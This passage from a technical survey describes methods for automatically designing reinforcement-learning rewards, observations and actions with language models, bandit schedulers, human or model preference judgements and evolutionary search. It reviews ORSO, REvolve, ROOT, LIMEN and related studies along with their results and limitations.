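Eureka trains every candidate for the same length of time, even one that has clearly failed after a tenth of it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate a set of rewards, for instance with a language model, and start a separate policy for each.
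2. Choose one reward and train its policy for a short while.
3. Measure the policy's fitness score and update the estimate for that reward.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training budget runs out, then return the best policy and its reward.

Step 2 can use any of several rules to choose a reward. The simplest, ε-greedy, usually picks the reward with the best score so far and occasionally picks one at random. It works well if early scores predict final ones, but otherwise it can settle on a reward too soon. Exp3 spreads training more widely across the candidate rewards. D³RB is designed to equalise the candidates' regret. A candidate's regret is the total gap between the best achievable score and the scores of the policies trained with it.

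Zhang and colleagues prove that with D³RB, with high probability, the regret of each candidate is at most

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) ln(K ln T / δ))

where n is the number of turns the best candidate has had, K the number of candidates, T the total number of turns and δ the allowed chance of failure. The number d is larger if the best candidate learns slowly, and c is a constant. The bound grows roughly with the square root of n, so the loss per turn shrinks as training continues.

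The proof for D³RB assumes that the same reward has the highest cumulative score after any number of turns. That rules out the case a designer should worry about most, in which one reward takes an early lead and then stalls while a slower one overtakes it. Zhang and colleagues use this case to show why a greedy rule is dangerous. D³RB may still work in this case in practice, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

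They tested the method with PPO on six Isaac Gym tasks, from balancing a pole to turning objects with a robot hand. With a fixed training budget, it found rewards that did 56 percent better on average than those chosen by training every candidate equally. Its rewards matched human-written ones on average, with up to eight times less computation.

### Why these gains do not rank the methods

These studies measured their gains on different tasks, with different language models and training budgets, so the percentages do not show which method is best. Even the results for Eureka, which most of them use for comparison, vary widely between studies. The table shows Eureka's scores on three tasks in two of the studies.

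| Study | Model | Ant | Humanoid | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 4.87 | 3.29 | 13.87 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5.77 | 5.44 | 22.55 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.35 | 7.95 | 25.48 |

RF-Agent's scores on Ant differ widely between studies. It scored 7.10 in Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, far below Eureka's 12.35 in the last row. When Liu and colleagues ran both methods under their own conditions, RF-Agent scored 12.34, level with Eureka. A fair ranking requires the same model, tasks and training budget for every method, which *A Bird's-Eye View* set out to provide.

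## Can human or model judgement replace a score?

All the searches described so far maximise a score that a program gives each trained policy. That program is easy to write when it only has to check whether a button is down or a drawer is open, but much harder to write for tasks like driving well or pushing a box gently. A score for good driving would have to balance speed, comfort and caution, which is about as difficult as writing the reward itself. But people can often recognise good driving when they see it, so some searches let a person or a model judge the policies instead.

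### Rating policies by people's choices

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, had people choose between videos of trained policies. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation for seven generations. The search divides the rewards into 13 separate populations, so that one early success can't take over the whole search. Each generation goes through these steps:

1. Pick a population, favouring those with high average ratings, then pick parents from it, again favouring high ratings.
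2. Ask GPT-4 either to change one component of a single parent or to combine the best components of two parents. Each happens half the time.
3. Train a policy with each new reward.
4. Show people pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long. They choose the better one or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what they liked and what needs to improve.
5. Convert the choices into ratings, and keep a new reward if it rates at least as high as the average of its population.

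GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it next revises that reward. Now and then, rewards also move between populations.

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If policies A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and the comparison changes A's rating to

R_A + K(S − E)

where S is 1 if people prefer A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they prefer B. K controls how far one result can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess, and A has 1,500 points against B's 1,600. Then E is 0.36. If people prefer A, it gains 32 × 0.64 ≈ 20 points and B loses 20. If they prefer B, which was the expected result, only 12 points change hands. The formula for E is the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, on a different scale.

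In the driving test, a simulated car had to drive through a town for 1,000 steps using camera images and a few sensor readings. A new group of people then compared the final policies with each other and with a human driver in the same simulator.

| Driver | What guided the search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1,586 |
| REvolve | People's choices and comments | 1,575 |
| REvolve | A hand-written score | 1,529 |
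| Eureka | People's choices and comments | 1,499 |
| Eureka | A hand-written score | 1,411 |
| Hand-written reward | – | 1,397 |

An 11-point gap on the usual Elo scale means that people would prefer the human driver about 52 percent of the time. They would prefer REvolve's policy to the one from Eureka with human feedback about 61 percent of the time.

When Hazra and colleagues measured all the policies with the hand-written score, the searches guided by people still did better than those that used the score directly. The comments may explain this, since they gave GPT-4 specific things to fix. But each method had only two runs, because training took so much computing time. One generation took about 50 hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors, so a full driving search took about two weeks. The human effort was modest in comparison, with ten people judging 20 pairs each per generation,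 or about 27 hours of video over the whole search.

The near tie with the human driver did not hold in harder conditions. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward to train new policies in two other settings. In a new landscape with similar traffic, REvolve's policy lasted 1,146 of 1,500 steps on average, compared with 759 for Eureka's. In heavier traffic, REvolve's policy lasted 135 of 1,000 steps and Eureka's 99, while the human driver completed them all. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, a better reward alone would not have solved the problem.

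### Asking a model to watch the videos

A vision-language model can do the watching instead. Lee and colleagues, whose run of Eureka produced the humanoid that threw its package, built the Reward Design Agent to catch this kind of behaviour. It uses GPT-5 for every step except training:

1. Split the instruction into subtasks. For the package, there are seven, such as standing behind it and placing both hands on it.
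2. Write four or eight reward programs, with components that correspond to the subtasks.
3. Train a policy with each program and record three attempts.
4. Look at 20 images from each attempt, along with the values of the reward components. Give each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explain why.
5. Keep the reward whose policy has the highest average score.
6. Reword the subtask that contributed most to any unintended behaviour, then revise the reward to match.

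Steps 3 to 6 run five times. In one round, the humanoid moved the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and reworded it to require continuous contact with both hands. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand 0, the average is 0.4 but the lower score is 0, so the robot gets no reward for pushing with one hand or with its torso.

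Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. The success rate is based on each benchmark's test of whether the robot reached the goal. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 judged from videos how well the robot followed the instruction.

| | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
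| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | slightly higher | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, the videos made little difference, although only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug in a charger. The humanoid tasks leave more room for reaching the goal in the wrong way. Early in the search on the package task, the agent's policy already succeeded every time, but its alignment was only 0.30. Further rounds raised its alignment to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

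Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the grader to reduce the risk that GPT-5 would favour its own work. But both are OpenAI models and may overlook the same things, and any judge working from video may miss forces and speeds. The scale is also unclear. The paper says a rating from 1 to 5 is divided by 5, so the lowest possible score is 0.2, yet it reports an alignment of 0.08 for the human-written reward on the package task.

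The search still uses a score to some extent, because GPT-5 is given the code that defines success and the prompt for revising a reward includes the policy's success rate. But the judgement from the videos determines which reward is kept, and it accounts for most of the gain in alignment. On the charger and package tasks, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies raised average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Splitting the task into subtasks then raised success to 1.0 but alignment only to 0.84. A search took 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid one.

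### Keeping a record of what each reward produced

A comment on a video is more useful if the search can compare it with what happened under earlier rewards. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) stores every attempt in a tree, as RF-Agent does, but each entry also describes what the robot did on video. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 discuss the next step: a proposer suggests which earlier reward to revise and how, a critic has to find at least one flaw in the plan and one attempt that the proposer overlooked, and a strategist makes the final decision. PPO trains a new policy from scratch, Gemini 3.1 Pro describes its videos, and the result is added to the tree. When the search ends, it returns the policy whose description best matches the request, so it needs no numerical fitness score.

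Five of the seven test tasks required a style of movement, such as making a four-legged robot trot or a simulated ant crawl sideways like a crab. Three other video models rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and coordination. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the best of the five comparison methods, Language to Rewards, averaged 3.56.

These ratings can be misleading. Language to Rewards was rated 4.61 for trotting, almost as high as ROOT's 4.67, but it scored 9.8 percent on a measure calculated from the simulator, while ROOT scored 86.8 percent. That measure multiplies scores for staying upright, matching the commanded speed, moving the right legs together and moving smoothly, so a robot that trots correctly but at the wrong speed could still score badly. Sadikoglu and colleagues themselves warn that video ratings cannot establish that the legs are moving correctly.

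People who compared videos of three of the behaviours preferred ROOT in 51 to 63 percent of the choices that weren't ties, which at the low end is close to an even split. The evidence that the record helps is stronger. On the same three behaviours, removing the record reduced average accuracy from 51 to 11 percent, and removing the video descriptions as well reduced it to 2 percent. These tests measured the final policy's performance with three seeds but didn't repeat the search, so some of the difference could come from luck in the search.

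Sadikoglu and colleagues also ran the trotting policy on a real Unitree Go2. Over seven or eight trials per controller, the robot stepped more regularly with this policy than with the manufacturer's controller or one trained on a hand-engineered reward.

### Voting between racing agents

Racing shows why a single number can be a poor judge. A driver should win but also race fairly, and it is hard to say how many places a collision should cost. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, built a search for Gran Turismo 7, a racing game with realistic physics. They compared its agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman agent whose reward experts had refined over time. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The search therefore gives each candidate a fifth of that training and tries not to train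 bad candidates at all:

1. GPT-4o writes a batch of rewards from a description of the task and a list of the game's variables.
2. A filter discards the rewards that agree least with the votes from earlier rounds.
3. An algorithm based on SAC trains an agent with each remaining reward, and also learns from the stored experience of the previous round's best agent.
4. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of agents, using video and driving data, and votes for the better one. Five agents would need ten comparisons.
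5. The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking.
6. A person watches the top agent and writes comments, which go into the next prompt with that agent's reward.

The filter in step 2 has nothing to work with in the first round, because there are no votes yet.

Ma and colleagues report that the search produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, as well as new driving behaviours requested in plain text. However, the experiments used only one car on one track, and one of the researchers wrote all the comments. The agents probably hadn't finished learning when GPT-4.1 compared them, so the search may have favoured rewards that agents learn from quickly over those that would have produced better agents after full training.

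### Checking a reward before training

The filter in the Gran Turismo search uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced. It measures how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between trajectories, which are records of what an agent did. For each pair that the person has compared, one calculates the return of both trajectories and checks which the reward ranks higher. The coefficient is

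σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 if every preference is reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example with four driving outcomes, one of which is a gamble between a safe drive and a crash.

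| Outcome | Return | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe drive, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four outcomes make six pairs. The person's ranking and the reward's ranking differ on only one pair, because the person would rather stay parked than risk a crash. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67. A designer can also use this disagreement to correct the reward. If a crash has a return of c, the expected return of risking one is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × c, which is below zero only when c is below −90. Changing c from −50 to −100 would therefore raise the coefficient to 1.

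The calculation takes almost no time, because it doesn't involve training a policy. CARD's check also avoids training, but it requires a record of which attempts succeeded, while the coefficient requires only preferences. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the coefficient. Adding a potential-based term doesn't change it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

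Like CARD's check, the coefficient doesn't show whether a reward is easy to learn from, and it can miss a loophole that doesn't appear in any of the compared trajectories. The trajectories should therefore show varied behaviour, but a small number may be enough. In a small version of Singh and colleagues' world with food and water, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those based on 1,200.

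### Do people design better rewards with the coefficient?

Muslimani and colleagues used the same world to test whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two reward functions, with an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories available throughout. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With it, they were right 93 percent of the time, and 95 percent when they also saw a plot of the rankings. They also found the task less demanding with the coefficient. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's fitness score, which also determined which choice was right, so a real person's ranking would probably be a less reliable guide.

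In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 participants had the harder job of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose between the two videos in each pair. All the participants saw the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

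Agents trained with those six people's final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were small. The second group's average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect result and four zeros would give. The coefficient made the work feel easier but hardly shortened it, because people adjusted their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

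A computer could make these adjustments instead, but a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of agreements the same, so the coefficient has no useful gradient. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how sharply the function separates them. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin has little influence on the weights, which limits the effect of mistaken preferences. Under the usual Bradley–Terry loss, such pairs still have a strong influence.

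In Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC learned reward weights for two driving styles from 118 preferences. The standard reward gives overtaking and the collision penalty a weight of 0.5 each. For aggressive driving, Soft-TAC gave overtaking a weight of 2.7 and removed nearly all of the collision penalty. For timid driving, it gave overtaking no weight and collisions a penalty of 2.4. The timid agents collided less than agents trained on the standard reward, but finished further back. People still had to choose the reward terms, as in earlier searches over weights.

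### Writing a reward that explains an expert's behaviour

Sometimes it is easier to show the right behaviour than to judge other people's or agents' attempts. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. Most recent methods represent this reward as a neural network, which is hard to inspect. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write it as code:

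1. The model sees examples of expert behaviour and writes a set of reward programs.
2. Each program gets a fitness score for how well it separates the expert's states from those of an agent that acts at random.
3. The model receives a program, usually a high-scoring one, with examples of states that it scored wrongly, and writes a new version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats this step many times.
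4. If needed, PPO trains a policy with the best program. The policy's behaviour joins the non-expert examples, and the search continues.

The fitness score is

f(r) = average of ln D over expert states + average of ln(1 − D) over other states

where D = e^r / (e^r + π), r is the reward for a state, and π is the probability that the policy would choose the action taken there. Suppose π is 0.5 throughout. A program that gives every state a reward of 0 has D = 0.67 everywhere and a fitness of −1.50. A program that gives expert states 2 and all others −2 has D = 0.94 and 0.21, and a fitness of −0.30. The search can therefore compare thousands of programs without training a policy for each one.

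On BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to find programs that separated the two kinds of state perfectly. Sapora and colleagues compared the resulting agents with agents trained on the true reward and with GAIL, an established method that uses a neural network to tell expert from agent. On a combined test of several tasks, agents trained with GRACE succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the true reward and 31 percent for GAIL, even though GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. On a task that involved opening a matching door, GRACE agents succeeded only 35 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the true reward.

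A reward that separated the states correctly was not always easy to learn from. In a task with two doors to open, agents got stuck until the language model rewrote the reward so that it rose steadily along the expert's path.

GRACE also did worse when each state contained many numbers. On Humanoid, agents trained with its rewards scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues think the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers.

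## Can observations and actions be designed automatically too?

Most of the searches described so far changed the reward and kept the observations and actions that engineers had chosen. Those choices can matter just as much as the reward. In Park and colleagues' tests, the score on Humanoid was zero with raw observations. For a new robot, nobody has made these choices yet, so if a search designs only the reward, much of the design work remains.

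### Choosing observations from a list

One early approach, *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019), left the final decision to a person. The agent starts with very few observations, so different situations can look identical to it. A program looks for cases where telling two such situations apart would let the agent act better, then prompts the designer to add a sensor or feature that separates them. In a small maze, one such distinction was enough for the agent to learn the best route. The tests used a simulated designer, so they do not show whether people could supply the sensors or features needed.

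Kim and Ha (2020), in *Observation Space Matters*, automated the whole choice for four simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, and moving forwards with three simple robots called Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah. Their search works as follows:

1. Start with readings that basic sensors could supply, such as joint angles and the body's orientation, and train a policy with SAC.
2. Add a random group of related observations, such as the body's velocity or flags that show which feet are touching the ground.
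3. Train a new policy for 200,000 steps (30,000 for the pendulum). Keep the group if the average reward during training goes up.
4. After keeping a group, test every number in the observation and remove those that do not help.
5. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses a separate policy trained with dropout, which blanks some inputs at random so that the policy cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. The test then replaces one input at a time with random values. If the policy does worse, the input was useful. Otherwise, the search removes it.

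Kim and Ha checked this on Hopper by adding the robot's horizontal position, which slows learning because good hopping doesn't depend on where the robot is. With a dropout rate of 10 percent, scrambling the position raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the test correctly marked it as harmful. Scrambling the forward speed cut the score to 529. With a dropout rate of only 1 percent, scrambling the position cut the score from 2,685 to 983 because the policy had come to rely on it, so the test would have kept the position. Adding random numbers or a clock didn't noticeably affect learning, so inputs that mislead the agent early on seem more harmful than useless ones.

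On three of the tasks, agents with the chosen observations learned at least as fast as agents with the starting sensors or the benchmark's standard observations. The search did poorly on HalfCheetah, where agents learn best from a small set of observations, because the method tends to add more than it removes. Over 30 searches on the three moving robots, it added the body's velocity 26 times and the foot-contact flags only five times. Engineers often fit contact sensors to walking robots, so a search like this could show which sensors a learned policy can do without. However, a real robot usually has to estimate its velocity.

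### New features written by a language model

A list contains only the observations that someone thought of. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4 write new observations as code. In a maze, for example, the state may contain the coordinates of the agent and the target, and a new feature can give the distance between them. The policy receives the new features together with the original state. GPT-4 also uses these features to write a bonus that is added to the task's own reward during training. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, instead search for the variables that the reward program reads, and leave the agent's observations unchanged.

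In each round, Wang and colleagues train several candidates briefly and tell GPT-4 how well each one did. They also report how smoothly the reward varies with each feature, using a measure called the Lipschitz constant. For a feature x and a reward r, it is the largest value of

|r₁ − r₂| / |x₁ − x₂|

over all pairs of recorded states. Suppose the reward differs by 1 between two states. If the feature differs by only 0.1, the ratio is 10, and a network would have to learn a steep function. If it differs by 2, the ratio is 0.5, which is easier. Wang and colleagues prove, under restrictive assumptions, that a lower constant helps the network that predicts future reward to converge. But the measure depends on units. Giving a distance in centimetres instead of metres divides the constant by 100 and tells the agent nothing new, so a low value alone does not identify a useful feature.

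They tested the method on five movement tasks and six robotics tasks, using five seeds and TD3, which reuses old experience as SAC does. The table shows the average gain over TD3 with the original state and reward. The gain is the relative increase in reward for the movement tasks, and the percentage-point increase in success rate, calculated from the reported results, for the robotics tasks.

| Version | Movement tasks | Robotics tasks |
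|---|---|---|
| New features and bonus | 29% | 30 points |
| New features only | 24% | 10 points |
| Bonus only | 21% | 6 points |
| Features and bonus, one round without feedback | 3% | 12 points |
| Eureka | −2% | 8 points |

A single task in each group accounts for much of the gain. Without Swimmer, the average gain on the movement tasks is 13 percent, and without FetchPush, the average gain on the robotics tasks is 19 points. In FetchPush, a robot arm has to push a block to a target. TD3 succeeded 7 percent of the time with the original observations, 91 percent with the full method, 78 percent with the features alone, and 6 percent with the bonus alone. On three tasks in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, the features alone never led to success, but the bonus alone did in 6 to 15 percent of attempts.

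The features and bonuses also helped two algorithms that the search had not used. On the robotics tasks, the average success rate rose by 34 points with PPO and 20 points with SAC.

### What happens when one search designs several parts

Park and colleagues tested whether Eureka could design more than the reward. They used the ANYmal task, GPT-4 and the usual 80 candidates, and kept every other part of the formulation as engineered. The score is e^(−gap), where the gap is between the commanded and actual motion, so a perfect policy would score 1. The human-written formulation scored 0.973.

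| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code |

GPT-4 could design each part well enough alone, so the difficulty was getting two parts right in the same candidate. If one in ten reward programs and one in ten observation programs were good, only one candidate in a hundred would have both, and Eureka tries 80. GPT-4 produced no working code when designing all three parts together, which suggests that it also struggled to write the longer programs. The experiment covers only one task, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between searches, so a repeat might produce quite different results for the joint designs.

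Improving one part at a time can also fail, although it avoids having to get everything right at once. Suppose a formulation scores 0.4 when its observations and reward are both raw, 0.3 when an engineer has improved only one of them, and 0.9 when both are improved. Either change alone lowers the score, so a search that changes one part at a time stops at 0.4, a local optimum.

Park and colleagues looked for local optima in three Isaac Gym tasks by training policies under many combinations of raw and engineered parts. They then traced a search that always makes the best single change. The search had an unrealistic advantage because it could swap in the engineers' version of any part, yet it still reached several local optima in every task. These optima differed in two to four parts. Chance differences between training runs may have produced some of these optima, but the result fits the much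 larger losses that Park and colleagues found when they removed single parts from a working formulation.

### Writing observations and rewards together

In May 2026, Jaswal and colleagues published a search that does design two parts at once. They call the pair of programs that compute the agent's observations and its reward an interface, and their system LIMEN. It works like this:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a description of the task and of the variables in the simulator's state, and writes both programs.
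2. A check rejects programs that crash or return data of the wrong shape. An observation may contain at most 512 numbers.
3. On the simpler tasks, a short training run rejects interfaces that almost never lead to success.
4. PPO trains three policies from scratch with different seeds. Their average success rate is the interface's fitness score.
5. The interface goes into an archive.
6. The search picks an interface from the archive, usually a high-scoring one, and Claude writes an improved version. The prompt also includes the best interfaces so far, some that are built differently, and recent failures with their error messages.

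The archive is a grid that keeps the search from refining one design over and over. One axis is the size of the observation, in steps of about 50 numbers. The other is the complexity of the reward program, measured by counting the elements of its code. Each cell keeps its best interface, so an interface with a simple reward and ten numbers in its observation does not compete with one that has an elaborate reward and 200 numbers. A search tries only 30 candidates and typically fills 15 to 20 cells, so few candidates compete for the same cell.

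Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on three tasks in a grid world and two with simulated robots. The success rates below come from ten new training runs with each winning interface, because a candidate can score highest in the search partly by luck.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pick up a blue pyramid in a nine-by-nine grid | 99% |
| Medium | Put a yellow pyramid next to a green square | 99% |
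| Hard | Find an object in a four-room grid and put it next to a yellow hexagon | 85% |
| Panda | Move a robot arm so that its gripper stays within 2 cm of a moving target on average | 45% |
| Go1 | Keep a four-legged robot standing, and within 10 cm of its starting point on average, despite repeated pushes | 48% |

With raw observations and a reward only for success, agents failed on every task except Easy.

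### Which part was holding the agent back

Jaswal and colleagues also ran searches that designed only the observations or only the reward, with the same number of candidates. Searching for a reward alone gave 19 percent success on Medium and 1 percent on Hard. Searching for observations alone gave 0 percent on Panda. No single-part search worked on all five tasks.

In the grid world, the main problem was the observations. By default, the agent gets a seven-by-seven view of its surroundings as a flat list of codes, and its network has to learn which codes matter and how the squares relate. LIMEN's observation for Medium has 102 numbers, including the direction and distance to each object, whether the agent is carrying the pyramid, and the best free square beside the green one. When the search designed only the observations, the agent reached 99 percent on this task with a reward that came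 only at the end.

Some of the gain may come from extra information rather than better organisation. The observation programs scan the entire grid, so they can give the agent the locations of objects outside the default view. Jaswal and colleagues did not test how much this contributed to the gain.

Panda has the opposite problem. The raw state already contains the positions of the gripper and the target, but the agent earns the basic reward only if its average error over 500 steps is below 2 cm. An untrained arm almost never manages that, so it has nothing to learn from, whatever it observes. The main part of LIMEN's reward gives credit at every step for a distance of d metres:

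0.6 exp(−½(d/0.02)²) + 0.3 exp(−½(d/0.05)²) + 0.1 exp(−½(d/0.15)²)

This is 0.04 at 20 cm, 0.12 at 10 cm and 0.74 at 2 cm. The third term guides the arm from far away, and the first rewards it for closing the last few centimetres.

On Panda, searching for the reward alone gave about 70 percent success, compared with 45 percent for the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues attribute the gap to the joint search's complicated observation, which has 94 numbers. Claude tends to write large observations when nothing limits their size, and used 174 numbers even for Easy. A penalty for size might help, but the researchers did not try one. The joint search could also have found the better solution, because an observation program can pass on the raw state unchanged, but it did not do so in 30 attempts.

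Searching for observations alone also did slightly better than the joint search on Easy, reaching 100 percent. Searching for both is useful because a designer with a new task may not know which part is the problem.

### Whether the feedback helped

A strong language model might write a good interface without any search. To test this, Jaswal and colleagues asked Claude for 30 separate interfaces for each of four tasks, using the same prompt but no feedback. They compared these with the best interface from the search, scoring both the same way with three seeds.

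| Task | Average of 30 separate interfaces | Best interface from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2.1% | 97% |
| Hard | 0.8% | 76% |
| Panda | 10.9% | 67% |
| Go1 | 21.5% | 55% |

Even the best of the 30 separate interfaces fell far short on every task, so the gap isn't only due to comparing an average with a best result. This is good evidence that Claude needed the training results to improve its designs, although searches on Hard varied a lot from run to run.

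One of the improvements on Go1 is an example of such a revision. An early reward gave credit for staying near the starting point only in proportion to how upright the robot was, so a robot that was tipping over got little guidance on where to go. A later version removed this condition and added observations, including the robot's position measured on two scales. Success rose from 32 to 55 percent, but the change in reward may not explain the whole increase.

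### The same interface under harder conditions

Jaswal and colleagues tested whether the robot interfaces would work outside the conditions used in the search. They changed the simulation and trained new policies with the same interfaces, using five seeds.

| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Go1: pushes twice as strong | 50.3% | 17.8% |
| Go1: more frequent pushes | 50.3% | 10.3% |
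| Panda: faster target | 53.9% | 45.1% |
| Panda: target follows a larger path | 53.9% | 29.9% |

The interfaces still worked to some extent, but it is hard to judge how robust they are, because all four changes make the task harder and would probably lower success with any interface. A fair test would compare them with another interface, either hand-written or found by a new search under the changed conditions.

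The larger path may have done more harm than the faster target because it probably made the observation program's predictions wrong. The program predicts where the target will be up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The simulator gives it the frequencies of the target's motion but not the size of the path, so the program probably contains the original size as a fixed number.

These predictions would also be a problem outside the simulator, where an arm would rarely have access to the formula for a target's motion. The Go1 observation similarly includes the exact force of each push. Nothing discourages a search that can read the whole simulator state from using such information, which raises the fitness score. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For a real robot, a designer could restrict the observation program to what the robot's sensors provide and still let the reward program read the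 whole simulator state, since the robot doesn't need the reward after training.

### Searching over a whole formulation

Two studies from 2025 searched over more parts. The first, by Wolgast and Nieße, is the power-grid study mentioned earlier. The agent sets the output of generators and other equipment to keep costs or losses low without overloading lines or letting voltages drift out of range. Their search has no language model. It treats the formulation as a list of 15 settings:

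- five for the reward, such as the weight on breaking a limit
- three for the mix of real and random grid conditions in training
- five that each add a type of observation
- one for the number of steps in an episode
- one for how the grid interprets the agent's actions

The researchers soon fixed the episode length at one step, because longer episodes did much worse. An evolutionary algorithm then tried 100 formulations for each of five problems, with three seeds each. It scored each formulation on cost and on how often the agent broke a limit, and kept every formulation that no other beat on both.

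The automated formulations did better than the hand-made one on some problems and equally well on others. The gains were clearest in meeting demand at the lowest generating cost and in keeping voltages in range while wasting as little power as possible. On both problems, the search found formulations that beat the hand-made one on cost and on staying within the limits. On a third problem, cutting power to some customers at the lowest cost, the hand-made formulation was generally competitive but often broke the limits, whatever weight the researchers put on them. The most cautious automated formulation found valid solutions 7 percent more often than a conventional solver. A larger share of random training conditions seems to explain the difference.

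Across all five problems, only two to five of the 15 settings had a statistically significant effect, depending on the measure. At the 5% significance level, about one in 20 settings with no real effect would look significant by chance, so one of these could be a false alarm. Adding observations of line loads and voltages helped agents stay within the limits, even though agents could in principle work out these values from what they already observed.

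The action setting was among the most consistently useful. Suppose low wind limits a turbine to half its rated power. If an action of 1 means full rated power, every action above 0.5 has the same effect, and the agent learns nothing from trying different values in that range. With the better setting, 1 means the most that the turbine can produce at that moment. The search found the same setting that an engineer had already chosen for the hand-made formulation.

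The winning formulations partly depended on DDPG, the learning algorithm used in the search. On one problem, switching to SAC gave almost perfect compliance with the limits but the highest costs of the four combinations tested. Wang and colleagues' features carried over to new algorithms more easily, though they measured this on different tasks.

The second study, *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025), also covered the learning algorithm. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program for the observations, then one for the actions and then one for the reward, with each prompt including the code written so far. After three to five rounds of training and revision, the model moved on to the network and the algorithm's settings.

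They tested this on simulated robots, driving and games with several agents. By their count, redesigning the formulation improved results in 83 percent of cases, and tuning the algorithm afterwards brought further gains in 67 percent. The largest gain from redesigning the formulation was 55 percent, for a four-legged robot trained with TD3, but the median across the 18 cases they counted was about 9 percent. The method keeps the best result from several attempts, so lucky training runs probably account for some of the smaller gains. The benchmarks also came with usable observations and rewards, so this was an easier test than LIMEN's, which started from the raw state.

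### Why actions remain the least explored part

In Park and colleagues' tests, using raw actions lowered performance on the Humanoid task almost as much as using raw observations, yet few search methods design actions. LIMEN leaves the actions fixed, as does Wang and colleagues' method. Wolgast and Nieße's search has a single yes-or-no setting for them. Wei and colleagues' system writes a full action program, but they did not test it separately from the observations and reward.

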